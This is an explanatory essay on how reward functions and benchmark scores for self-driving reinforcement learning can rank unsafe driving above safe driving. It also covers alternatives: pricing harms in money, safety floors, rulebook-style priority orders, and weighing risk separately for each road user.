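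A reward can rank outcomes in the wrong order in two ways. First, the reward for progress can outweigh the collision penalty, as it did in CARLA and CIRL. CARLA's reward gave one point per metre and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, equal to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It deducted 100,000 times as much, 2 points, for veering fully into another lane. CIRL's deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle, which a car doing 60 km/h earned back in a sixth of a second. Second, the penalty for driving slowly can outweigh the penalty for crashing. The hierarchical planner had a serious crash penalty, but it also lost points at every step for driving below its target speed, so a parked car scored far lower than a crashed one.

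Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with their estimate of how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States crashes. Even under the strictest reward, LeTS-Drive's, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would score higher by driving than by parking.

The review is limited because one of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, where crashes injure no one, and because Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers. However, no plausible change to those assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap.

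Researchers have a practical reason for setting low collision penalties. A policy crashes constantly at the start of training, and if the penalty is too large, the best thing it can learn is not to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a reward consisting only of a collision penalty led to policies with near-zero speed, and that another reward with large safety penalties often led to overcautious driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision weight during training until it reaches its true value.

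### Newer rewards

Several rewards from 2025 fail the same kind of test. The simplest is in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision. A collision doesn't end the trip, so a car that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, more than a parked car. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and −50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road.

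By contrast, the reward for the electric truck in the section on training is in euros. A 3 km trip at the cheapest speed makes a profit of about €0.73, and a collision costs €1,000.

| Reward | Arrivals needed to offset one crash |
|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 0.75 |
| Risk-aware driving | 0.5 |
| Ethics-aware driving, vehicle | 0.4 |
| Ethics-aware driving, pedestrian or cyclist | 0.6 |
| Electric truck | About 1,360 |

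The truck's figure corresponds to about 4,100 km per collision if staying parked carries no penalty. That is about twice the drunk teenager's distance, but only 1/200 of the average US driver's.

The figures for the risk-aware and ethics-aware rewards leave out the smaller rewards that both studies give at each step for things like progress and smoothness. They also don't account for any separate limit on risk, which safe reinforcement learning usually adds and which can make a policy much safer than the reward alone would.

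Some newer designs multiply terms instead of adding them. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), each step's reward is the progress made, multiplied by factors for lane position, speed, time to collision and comfort. No factor falls below 0.1, so these factors can shrink the reward for progress but can't make it negative. A collision, or leaving the road by more than half a metre, replaces the reward for the whole 3.2-second stretch with −5. How much good driving a crash cancels depends on how progress is scaled. If full progress earned 1 point per step, a perfect stretch would earn 27.5 points and offset five crashes. If it earned 1 point for the whole stretch, a crash would cancel five stretches, or 16 seconds of driving.

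*CaRL* gives points in proportion to route progress, up to 100 for completing the route, and a collision ends the trip and subtracts 1 point. Crashing halfway therefore scores 49, compared with 0 for staying parked. Because the routes are 1 to 2 km long, the collision penalty equals the reward for driving 10 to 20 metres.

A good defence of this design is that only a policy that finishes without an infraction scores the maximum of 100 points, so the best policy under the reward is also the best driver. But the ranking can go wrong when no available policy is perfect. Suppose one policy crashes halfway on 4% of routes and finishes the rest, while another never crashes but always stops after 95% of the route. The crashing policy averages 97.96 points and the cautious one 95.

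### Hints, omissions and tuning

Many rewards include terms for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Engineers add these terms, a practice called reward shaping, because a policy learns faster from frequent feedback than from one reward at the end of a trip. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed, and of the eight they examined closely, none separated the shaping terms from the real goals.

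Rewards and penalties added as hints can make a policy worse at the task. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A reward for getting closer to the destination, with no matching penalty for moving away, lets a car collect points by driving in circles. *CaRL* trained policies with an older reward design that gave points for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Some of these policies waited through green lights so they could collect points for standing still at the next red light.

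One kind of hint is safe. Give every situation s a value Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the destination, and add the change in that value at each step. Over a trip of T steps, the additions cancel except at the ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero wherever a trip ends, every trip from the same starting point gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. A car that drives in a circle returns to the same Φ and gains no bonus. If training uses a discount factor γ, the bonus at each step must be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead.

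*CaRL* also gives evidence that hints in the reward can limit the benefit of more training. With small batches of data, the older, heavily shaped reward led to a driving score of 34, against 21 for the simple reward. With batches four times larger, the score fell to 2 for the shaped reward and rose to 38 for the simple one. With 30 times the data, a version of the simple reward reached 64.

A score that omits an objective gives it a weight of zero, so no amount of harm to that objective can outweigh the smallest gain elsewhere. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that nine of the publications it covered left out comfort, and that fuel and cost were consistently missing. Most of the publications add the terms together without weighting them, so each term's relative weight depends on its units.

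A dozen of them also use a flat penalty for any collision, so a scrape at walking pace gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h. Braking before an unavoidable crash doesn't reduce the penalty either. A penalty that grows with the square of the speed, like LeTS-Drive's, avoids both problems.

Other terms count the same thing twice. A reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car itself under both. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists bonuses for every time step without a collision, which a parked car also earns.

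Most teams set their weights by trial and error, training a policy, watching it drive, changing the reward and repeating. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. The method catches the most obvious failures, but it fits the weights to one algorithm, one simulator and often a shorter training run than the final one. It also makes comparisons with other algorithms unfair, because the reward suits the one used for tuning. Changing the weights is reasonable when watching the car teaches the designers something about what they want, such as that passengers dislike late braking.

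### How the main benchmarks combine their terms

Benchmark scores matter more than any one team's reward function because many teams tune their systems to raise those scores. The three most common benchmarks all multiply some terms, and two of them also average other terms.

CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor P, which starts at 1 and falls with every infraction:

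$$\text{DS} = \text{route completion} \times P$$

Suppose each collision multiplies P by 0.6. A car that finishes the route with one collision scores 60, and a car that stops safely halfway scores 50. Each additional collision also lowers the score by less. A car that finishes loses 40 points for the first, 24 for the second and about 14 for the third. *DriveDPO* (2025) notes that the CARLA-based Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which counts only the routes that a car finishes in time without a violation.

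The nuPlan closed-loop score uses gates, which are factors that can reduce the whole score to zero, for failures such as at-fault collisions and leaving the road. It multiplies them by a weighted average:

$$\text{CLS} = \text{gates} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 4\,\text{SL} + 2\,\text{C}}{16}$$

EP is progress, TTC is time to collision, SL is compliance with the speed limit and C is comfort. NAVSIM has two versions of its score. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) and *Vault* (2026) give them as

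$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, DDC for driving in the right direction and TLC for obeying traffic lights. LK is lane keeping, and HC and EC are two measures of comfort.

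The gates apply within each scene, but the benchmark averages scores over thousands of scenes, so a planner can make up for a collision in one scene with more progress in others. Take a planner that never collides, has progress of 0.90 and is perfect on everything else. Its PDMS is 11.5/12 = 0.958. A second planner causes a collision in one of every 100 four-second scenes, or once every 400 seconds of driving, and has progress of 0.93 in the rest. It averages 0.99 × 11.65/12 = 0.961 and ranks higher.

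Driving also outscores staying put at a low success rate. A car that starts at rest and doesn't move gets full marks for time to collision and comfort, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. A perfect plan scores 1 and a collision with another vehicle scores 0. Driving therefore scores higher on average once more than 58% of plans are perfect, even if all the others hit another vehicle. At 10 metres per second, that success rate means one crash every 76 metres.

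The second version also compares each plan with what the human driver did. According to *CLOVER* (2026), if the human broke a rule in the same scene, the planner gets full marks for that rule. *DriveFuture* (2026) distinguishes two versions of EPDMS, one from the original evaluation software and one from a corrected release, so EPDMS results are comparable only when they come from the same release.

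### Two planners that swap places

The two NAVSIM versions can rank the same plans differently. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) scored the published versions of many planners with both. The table compares two of these planners and includes the terms added in the second version on which they differ most.

| | DiffusionDrive v2 | GTRS-Dense, distilled |
|---|---|---|
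| PDMS | **0.909** | 0.903 |
| EPDMS | 0.855 | **0.879** |
| Driving direction | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| Lane keeping | 0.840 | 0.866 |
| Comfort with recent motion | 0.891 | 0.977 |

DiffusionDrive v2 leads the other planner by 0.006 on PDMS but trails it by 0.024 on EPDMS, a swing of 0.030. The planners are the same in both comparisons, and only the list of scored criteria differs. Comfort has a weight of 2/16, so the 0.086 gap in comfort contributes about 0.011 to the swing. The weighted gap in lane keeping contributes 0.003, and driving direction, which acts as a gate, contributes about 0.008. Together, these three criteria explain roughly 0.022 of the swing.

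Zhu and colleagues also compared 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on everything PDMS measures, except that one trajectory in each pair was on the wrong side of the road, for 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score was 0.00002, because the first version of PDMS gives driving direction a weight of zero.

Pass/fail scoring also hides differences between planners. NAVSIM's comfort term failed in only 0.14% of one set of evaluations, so almost every planner gets those points however jerky its plans are. On nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised one planner's closed-loop score by 0.034 with traffic that replayed recordings and by 0.067 with traffic that reacted to the car, but its peak forward jerk rose in both cases.

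### Agreement with people and with closed-loop driving

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared EPDMS with human judgement. It found that the trained drivers who recorded the NAVSIM data score only 0.90 to 0.92, mostly because they edge out of their lane to pass an obstacle or hold back where caution makes sense. Its test set has 1,166 pairs, each with the human trajectory and an alternative that differs in lane keeping or progress. EPDMS gave the higher score to the trajectory people preferred in 41.4% of pairs, less than the 50% expected by chance. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, reached 76% after training on similar pairs.

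Those pairs were chosen to concentrate on cases where EPDMS does badly, so 41.4% is weak evidence of how it does in ordinary driving. The paper's main author also labelled the whole test set alone.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked more people a simpler question, which was whether a clip showed reasonable driving in its context. EPDMS scored a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's own judge, a vision-language model that decides which rules apply to a scene before the software checks them, did so 79% of the time. With a pass mark of 0.7, EPDMS classified 67% of the clips correctly, while calling every clip reasonable would have been correct for 76.7%. The dataset exaggerates the problem because it consists of clips in which human drivers broke the score's rules.

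These results show that EPDMS is a poor guide to unusual situations, but they don't show that a learned judge should replace it. A developer can check why a rule gave a plan a low score, which is much harder with a neural network.

Better scores also don't always lead to better closed-loop driving. Zhu and colleagues tested five planners before and after optimisation on 288 difficult scenes, under two conditions. In one, a tracking controller followed each plan approximately, which smoothed out abrupt movements. In the other, the car moved exactly as planned. After optimisation, three planners improved with the controller but got worse without it. One of them, Qwen-Drive, gained 0.136 with the controller and lost 0.388 without it, where it left the road 111 times, up from 26. The other two planners improved in both conditions.

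The result means that a gain may depend on a controller that behaves like the one in the benchmark. Those three gains may still be useful, because a real car always has a controller between the plan and the wheels.

### The case for one score

Someone who has seen all these failures might want to give up on single scores. The strongest reason to keep one comes from expected-utility theory. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions for consistent choices between gambles:

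- The chooser can compare any two gambles.
- The preferences never go round in a circle.
- If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into two others doesn't change which of them is better.

They proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest average utility.

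The proof also shows how to find the utilities. If a crash has a utility of 0 and arriving has a utility of 1, the utility of staying parked is the probability p at the indifference point, where the chooser has no preference between parking and a gamble that ends in arrival with probability p and in a crash otherwise. For someone who would rather stay parked than ride 10 km in a car that crashes more than once in 500,000 km, p is 0.99998.

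Trading safety against time at inconsistent rates also wastes one or the other. Suppose that slowing down adds 10 minutes of travel time for each near-crash avoided on one street and 2 minutes on another. A car that slows down only on the first street is following a dominated policy, because it could slow down on the second instead, avoid just as many near-crashes and save 8 minutes for each. A car that accepted up to 5 minutes of delay per near-crash avoided on both streets would slow down only on the second.

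An automated vehicle also can't postpone trade-offs between objectives. If it passes a cyclist with a metre to spare and saves four seconds, it has traded risk for time, even if no one specified how much risk a second is worth.

The theorem shows that some function of the outcomes exists, but not that the function is a weighted sum, as its users sometimes assume. Knox and colleagues compare two ride services, one that always drops passengers halfway and one that cancels half of its trips and completes the rest. A reward proportional to progress gives both the same score, but most commuters would choose the one that cancels. A utility function can reflect that preference by rating a halfway drop-off below no trip at all, which is impossible with a fixed number of points per kilometre.

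The conditions are also open to dispute. Someone who thinks no time saving can justify any added risk of death rejects the third condition, because to them any chance of a crash is worse than staying parked. The theorem also describes a single chooser, but passengers, cyclists and manufacturers each have their own utilities.

### Money as the common unit

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the score in money, so that the weights become prices that people outside the project can check. A trip's score would be the expected net gain to everyone it affects, with harms priced at what people would pay to avoid them.

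Governments already price the risk of death this way. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020, and the department raises it as prices and incomes grow. The figure adds up many small payments for small reductions in risk, and doesn't measure what a particular person's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

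At the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected cost of deaths is about 13 cents a mile, so a policy that halved the death rate would be worth about 6 cents a mile. If passengers value their time at $20 an hour, that equals the value of 11 extra seconds per mile, or about 9% more travel time at 30 mph. Including the cost of injuries would justify more delay.

Even a reasonable price for a life gives a low indifference point. Suppose a ride is worth $2 per km to the passenger beyond its other costs. At $11.6 million per death, the indifference point is 5.8 million km per death. US drivers average about 148 million, so a car 25 times as deadly would still score higher than a parked one. The indifference point is this low because the comparison with parking assumes that the passenger would otherwise stay at home. If they would otherwise take an equally quick and cheap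 ride with a human driver, any increase in risk makes the automated car worse. Knox and colleagues' test can therefore be used to identify a very bad reward, but passing it doesn't show that a reward is strict enough to justify replacing human drivers.

The value of a statistical life also leaves things out:

- It applies to small risks. Almost nobody would accept certain death for $11.6 million, so the figure doesn't tell a car what to do when one identifiable person is in immediate danger.
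- It counts a death the same whoever took the risk. A passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, but a cyclist hit by the same car did neither.
- People with more money can pay more to avoid the same risk. A single national figure keeps poorer people's lives from counting for less, but it then no longer measures what any particular group would pay.

Other harms have no official price to start from. Breaking the law can lead to fines, time in court or prison, and Knox and colleagues found no obvious way to convert these penalties into one another. The penalties also leave out the harm to everyone else. Passenger ratings are biased, and asking for one after every trip would annoy people. Repeat use of the service may be a better measure.

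Adding up dollars also hides who gains and who loses. If a faster route through a residential street saves passengers $100,000 a year but exposes residents to noise and crash risk valued at $90,000, the score rises by $10,000 even though the residents are worse off.

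## Safety as a floor or a first priority

In any score that adds up the objectives, even in dollars, enough saved travel time can outweigh an extra crash. There are two main ways to restrict this trade-off. A safety floor sets a minimum level of safety, and the planner optimises everything else among the policies that meet it. A priority order ranks the objectives, so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied or satisfied.

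### The price inside a floor

A safety floor is the epsilon-constraint method with safety as the limited objective. Write t for travel time and r for the crash rate, which must not exceed $r_{\max}$. Many solvers fold the limit into the objective using a multiplier λ, which can't be negative:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = t(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(r(\pi) - r_{\max}\big)$$

If the fastest policy already meets the limit, λ is zero and the floor changes nothing. Otherwise the floor is binding, and when travel time changes smoothly with the limit, λ is the travel time saved per unit increase in the allowed crash rate.

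Take an invented street where driving at v km/h takes 60/v minutes per km and causes (v/40)² injury crashes per million km. A limit of one crash per million km caps the speed at 40 km/h. In general, the quickest trip under a limit r takes $1.5/\sqrt{r}$ minutes per km, so

$$\lambda = -\frac{dt}{dr} = 0.75\,r^{-3/2}$$

A safety floor implies a price for avoiding injuries at the margin, even if the regulator set it in the belief that injuries have no price. At r = 1, λ is 0.75 minutes per km. Over a million km, that is 12,500 hours for each injury crash avoided, or $250,000 if an hour is worth $20. A limit of r = 0.5 would lower the speed to 28 km/h and raise the implied price to about $707,000.

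A weighted sum fixes the weight given to a crash and lets the crash rate vary, while a floor fixes the crash rate and lets the implied weight vary. The difference matters when technology improves. Suppose better sensors halve the crash rate on the street at every speed. With the floor at one crash per million km, the car speeds up to 57 km/h and crashes as often as before, so the whole improvement goes into speed unless someone tightens the floor. With a fixed weight of 12,500 hours per crash, the car speeds up to 50 km/h and crashes 21% less often.

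A safety floor can limit the fleet's average crash rate or the crash rate on each street. With a fleet-wide limit, vehicles trade time for safety at the same rate everywhere. With a separate limit for each street, they give up more time per crash avoided where crashes are harder to prevent, so the fleet loses more time for the same number of crashes. However, separate limits cap the risk to the people who live on any one street.

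Reinforcement learning can use the same multiplier. After each batch of simulated trips, the algorithm updates λ with

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat r - r_{\max})\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the measured crash rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. Rare crashes are a problem here as well. Most batches contain none, so λ drifts down until the policy becomes careless enough to crash, and then jumps.

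### Safety as several constraints

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who originated the UL 4600 safety standard for automated vehicles, argues that one floor is too few. In a 2025 interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he lists several conditions that a vehicle without a human driver should meet:

- **Net risk:** total harm is acceptably low.
- **Risk transfer:** the vehicle doesn't shift too much risk onto vulnerable people.
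- **Negligent behaviour:** it rarely does things that would count as reckless in a human driver.
- **Specific dangerous behaviours:** it rarely repeats the kind of fault that might lead to a safety recall.
- **Ethics and equity:** its behaviour reasonably fits social norms and legal requirements.

Only a vehicle that meets all of them should go on to optimise something else, whether that is further safety or profit.

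A lower average crash rate satisfies only the first condition. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every person it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. They imagine another that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death involves an automated car rolling through a stop sign. They also quote Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians.

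Dominance precisely expresses the condition on risk transfer. If each group of road users has its own risk objective, a net-risk test compares only total risk, while a test that no group may be worse off requires the automated fleet to be at least as safe as human driving for every group. Goodall's fleet saves a net 900 lives, so it passes the first test, but it fails the second because at least one group faces more risk.

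A good average safety record can also come from features other than the driving software. Koopman and Widen describe cars whose automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes while their driving software causes some. Such cars can have fewer crashes than an older fleet without the braking system, even if they would be safer with the driving software switched off. In one data set they cite, early users of an automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than off, although they still crashed much less often than the US fleet as a whole.

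Each added condition is another possible reason to veto a fleet that would save 900 lives. If the harm can't be separated from the benefit, a veto means losing those 900 lives. In most of these examples, the two can be separated. Software that runs stop signs can be repaired, so a veto would probably delay the fleet until the repair, and the repaired fleet would be better on both counts.

Showing that a fleet is no worse for a particular group of road users, such as cyclists, takes far more driving than showing that it is better on average, as the cyclist figures in the IIHS study illustrate. Negligent behaviour is easier to check, since video of a car running a red light is immediately strong evidence about that car.

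### Rulebooks

The most developed priority order for driving comes from the self-driving car company nuTonomy. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance and larger numbers mean worse violations. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between some of them.

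Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. In a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented path lengths, a parked vehicle sticks out into the lane, and the car can squeeze past or cross the lane line.

| Rule | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Don't get stuck behind the obstacle | 0 | 0 |
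| Keep clear of the obstacle | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 1 |
| Keep the path short, metres | 50 | 51 |

The rule about getting stuck ranks first and path length last, with clearance and lane keeping unranked relative to each other in between. The two trajectories tie on the first rule. Squeezing past is worse on clearance and crossing the line is worse on lane keeping, so the trajectories are incomparable and the developer has to choose. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses the line, and with the opposite ranking it squeezes past. When Censi and colleagues ran both rankings in their planner, the path changed accordingly.

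If no rule outranks any other, outcomes are compared by ordinary dominance, and the best ones form the Pareto frontier. If every rule has its own rank, the comparison is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. Rulebooks cover everything between these extremes, and each added priority can only shrink the set of undominated options. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which builds a controller on rulebooks, also allows rules of equal rank. Censi and colleagues let developers combine such rules into a single weighted sum with positive weights.

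A ranking can also make a crash worse. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the oncoming lane. The car was moving at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at 3.5 metres per second squared at most, so it needed 12.9 metres to stop. Under a single rule against all collisions, it swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed.

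nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups.

### Planning and learning with priorities

Most optimisation software needs a single number to minimise, and a strict priority order over continuous quantities can't be turned into one. Suppose a score ranked crash risk first and travel time second. At each level of risk, a 20-minute trip would score better than a 30-minute one, leaving a gap between the two scores. Any trip with a higher risk would score worse than both, so the gaps for different levels of risk would never overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible levels of risk than fractions, so no such score can exist.

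The usual way to handle ranked rules is to optimise the top rule first, then the next one without making the first any worse, and so on down the list. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out that this method can get stuck because each step ignores the rules below it. They instead start with a weighted sum of all the rules and gradually shrink the weights of the lower ones during the search.

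They compared the two methods on 150 recorded driving scenes with five rules. In 117 scenes, the two results were within 0.001 of each other on every rule. They then built 15 variants of a scene in which a car cuts in and joins a traffic jam. The step-by-step method stayed behind the jam every time. The new method changed into the free lane in 14 variants, and its result ranked higher in 13. In the other two, it briefly broke the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder. However, the new method's mean violation of the top rule, which covers collisions and clearance, was 0.0038, against 0.00006 for the step-by-step method. Applying the priority order to the averages would therefore favor the step-by-step method.

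In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) combine ranked rules into a single score by rounding each rule's violation to a level. With levels from 0 to 9, for example, the levels become the digits of one number, most important rule first. A trajectory that scores 099 then beats one that scores 100, even though it has the highest violation level on both lower rules. Their planner does the same with binary digits. The method works because rounding leaves a finite number of levels, but it treats any two violations within the same level as equal.

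Learned policies have usually turned priorities back into weights. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) puts a rulebook into the reward by giving each level a coefficient between 0 and 1, so enough progress can still offset a violation of a higher-priority rule. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the levels separate. Its network predicts a range of possible future rewards for each action on safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. At each level, the policy discards any action that is worse than another by more than a tolerance, then compares the remaining actions at the next level.

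They tested it in the CARLA simulator at junctions without traffic lights and compared it with a policy trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards. Each cell gives the share of trips with a collision, then the share that succeeded.

| Traffic density | Weighted sum | Priorities, tolerance 0.4 | Priorities, tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8%, 73.7% | 21.7%, 76.3% | 17.5%, 81.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.2%, 51.3% | 40.3%, 58.0% | 31.4%, 67.9% |
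| 1.0 | 53.8%, 43.4% | 51.2%, 45.5% | 35.3%, 63.7% |

The stricter tolerance gave fewer collisions and more successful trips at every density. However, the team trained each policy only three times, and the weighted-sum results varied widely between runs. They reported no tolerance below 0.2, so it is unclear at what point a stricter tolerance starts to reduce progress. A policy that ranked safety first still collided on 35% of trips. A priority order determines how a policy chooses among the actions it has learned to evaluate, but doesn't make those evaluations accurate.

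### Why strict priority parks the car

The standard objection to putting safety strictly first is that risks are almost never exactly equal, so the other objectives would almost never affect the choice. Suppose one way of driving across town takes 60 minutes with a crash risk of 1.00 in ten million, and another takes 20 minutes with a risk of 1.01 in ten million. A planner that puts safety strictly first would choose the 60-minute trip, or keep the car parked if that were safer than either.

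Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that moral theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when outcomes are uncertain. On the road, a rule that forbids only actions certain to cause a crash is irrelevant because hardly any crash is certain in advance, while a rule that forbids any avoidable risk of a crash is absurdly demanding. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an engineering version of the problem, in which a learned policy gives up a large gain in progress for a negligible gain in clearance and ends up standing still.

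Rulebooks mostly avoid this because a rule stops counting once a car complies with it. If a rule requires 1.5 metres of clearance from a cyclist, passing at 1.6 metres and passing at 2 metres both score zero, so the next rule decides between them. The 117 tied scenes suggest that ties at zero are common. But someone had to choose the 1.5-metre threshold, and so decide that extra safety beyond it counts for nothing against a shorter trip.

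The general reply to the objection is to use thresholds, either by ignoring risks below some level or by treating nearly equal risks as tied. Whether a risk falls below the level depends on how finely you divide the driving. A car that accepts a seemingly negligible crash risk of one in a billion every second at 36 km/h does so 100 million times per million km, which adds up to 0.1 expected crashes. At one in a hundred million per second, the total is one crash per million km, close to the US average of about 1.2 police-reported crashes. A limit therefore has to apply to a trip or a distance, and as with any other safety floor, tightening it slightly then means giving up some of another objective, such as efficiency or comfort.

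Treating close risks as tied can make preferences circular. For example, this can happen with three hypothetical policies when any difference in risk of up to 1 counts as a tie.

| Policy | Crashes per million km | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.0 | 30 |
| Medium | 1.8 | 25 |
| Fast | 2.6 | 20 |

Medium beats Slow because their risks are tied and Medium is quicker. Fast beats Medium for the same reason. But Slow beats Fast because the gap in their risks is 1.6. This cycle breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and a planner that compared policies in pairs could settle on any of the three, depending on where it started.

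Filtering level by level, as Abouelazm and colleagues do, avoids the circular ranking. Fast is eliminated on safety because Slow is much safer, and then Medium beats Slow on time. Without Slow, though, Fast would win. Adding Slow therefore changes the choice from Fast to Medium even though Slow itself is not chosen, a flaw that min-max normalisation shares. Measuring every option against a fixed limit avoids both problems, but it makes the trade-off change abruptly at the limit. A small gain in time is enough to justify more risk just under the limit, while no gain is enough just over it.

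### One safety axis, many people at risk

A floor or a priority on total crash risk treats the passenger's risk and the cyclist's as the same, but they differ even in a single collision. If a 1,500 kg car and a 90 kg cyclist collide head-on at a combined speed of 10 metres per second and stay together, the cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that calculates a separate risk for every road user. At each step it works as follows:

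1. It generates many candidate trajectories.
2. For each road user and each trajectory, it multiplies the probability of a collision at each moment by the expected harm, and keeps the highest value. The harm estimate comes from US crash data and depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and people outside them.
3. It sets aside trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others remain.
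4. It picks the trajectory with the lowest sum of risk, travel and comfort costs. If none passed step 3, only the risk cost counts.

The planner combines a floor, a priority order and a weighted sum. The risk cost is itself a weighted sum of four principles: the average risk, the average difference in risk between pairs of people, the greatest harm anyone could suffer, and a discount for people responsible for the danger.

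In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks, those to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical planner, and those to the car were about the same as under the selfish planner. The simulated crashes give weaker support for the ethical planner, since harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The team attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users never reacted to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test.

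The simulations weighted the principles equally, which can lead to a perverse choice. In an example with invented risks, a vehicle can choose among three equally quick and comfortable trajectories past a cyclist.

| Trajectory | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Average plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
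| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Trajectory 2 has a slightly higher total risk than trajectory 1 but spreads it far more evenly, and many people would accept that trade-off. A single safety axis would show only that trajectory 2 is worse. But trajectory 3 also scores better than trajectory 1, although it lowers nobody's risk and makes the passenger's risk five times as high. Removing dominated trajectories before scoring the rest would prevent this, as long as each person's risk counts as a separate objective.

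According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict in some situations. The 2026 paper adds that Geisslinger and colleagues estimate every risk from the car's point of view. A car may correctly estimate that overtaking through another driver's blind spot is safe, while the other driver can't predict the manoeuvre at all.

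Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with planners that minimised the car's risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Compared with the first planner, the averaging one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The planner that minimised only the risk to others had the highest total risk, because it put so much on the car's own passengers. These are modelled risks rather than crashes, the other vehicles didn't react, and the researchers chose by hand how well other drivers could predict the car. The first two planners mark the ends of a frontier between the car's risk and everyone else's, which a chart with one safety axis can't show.

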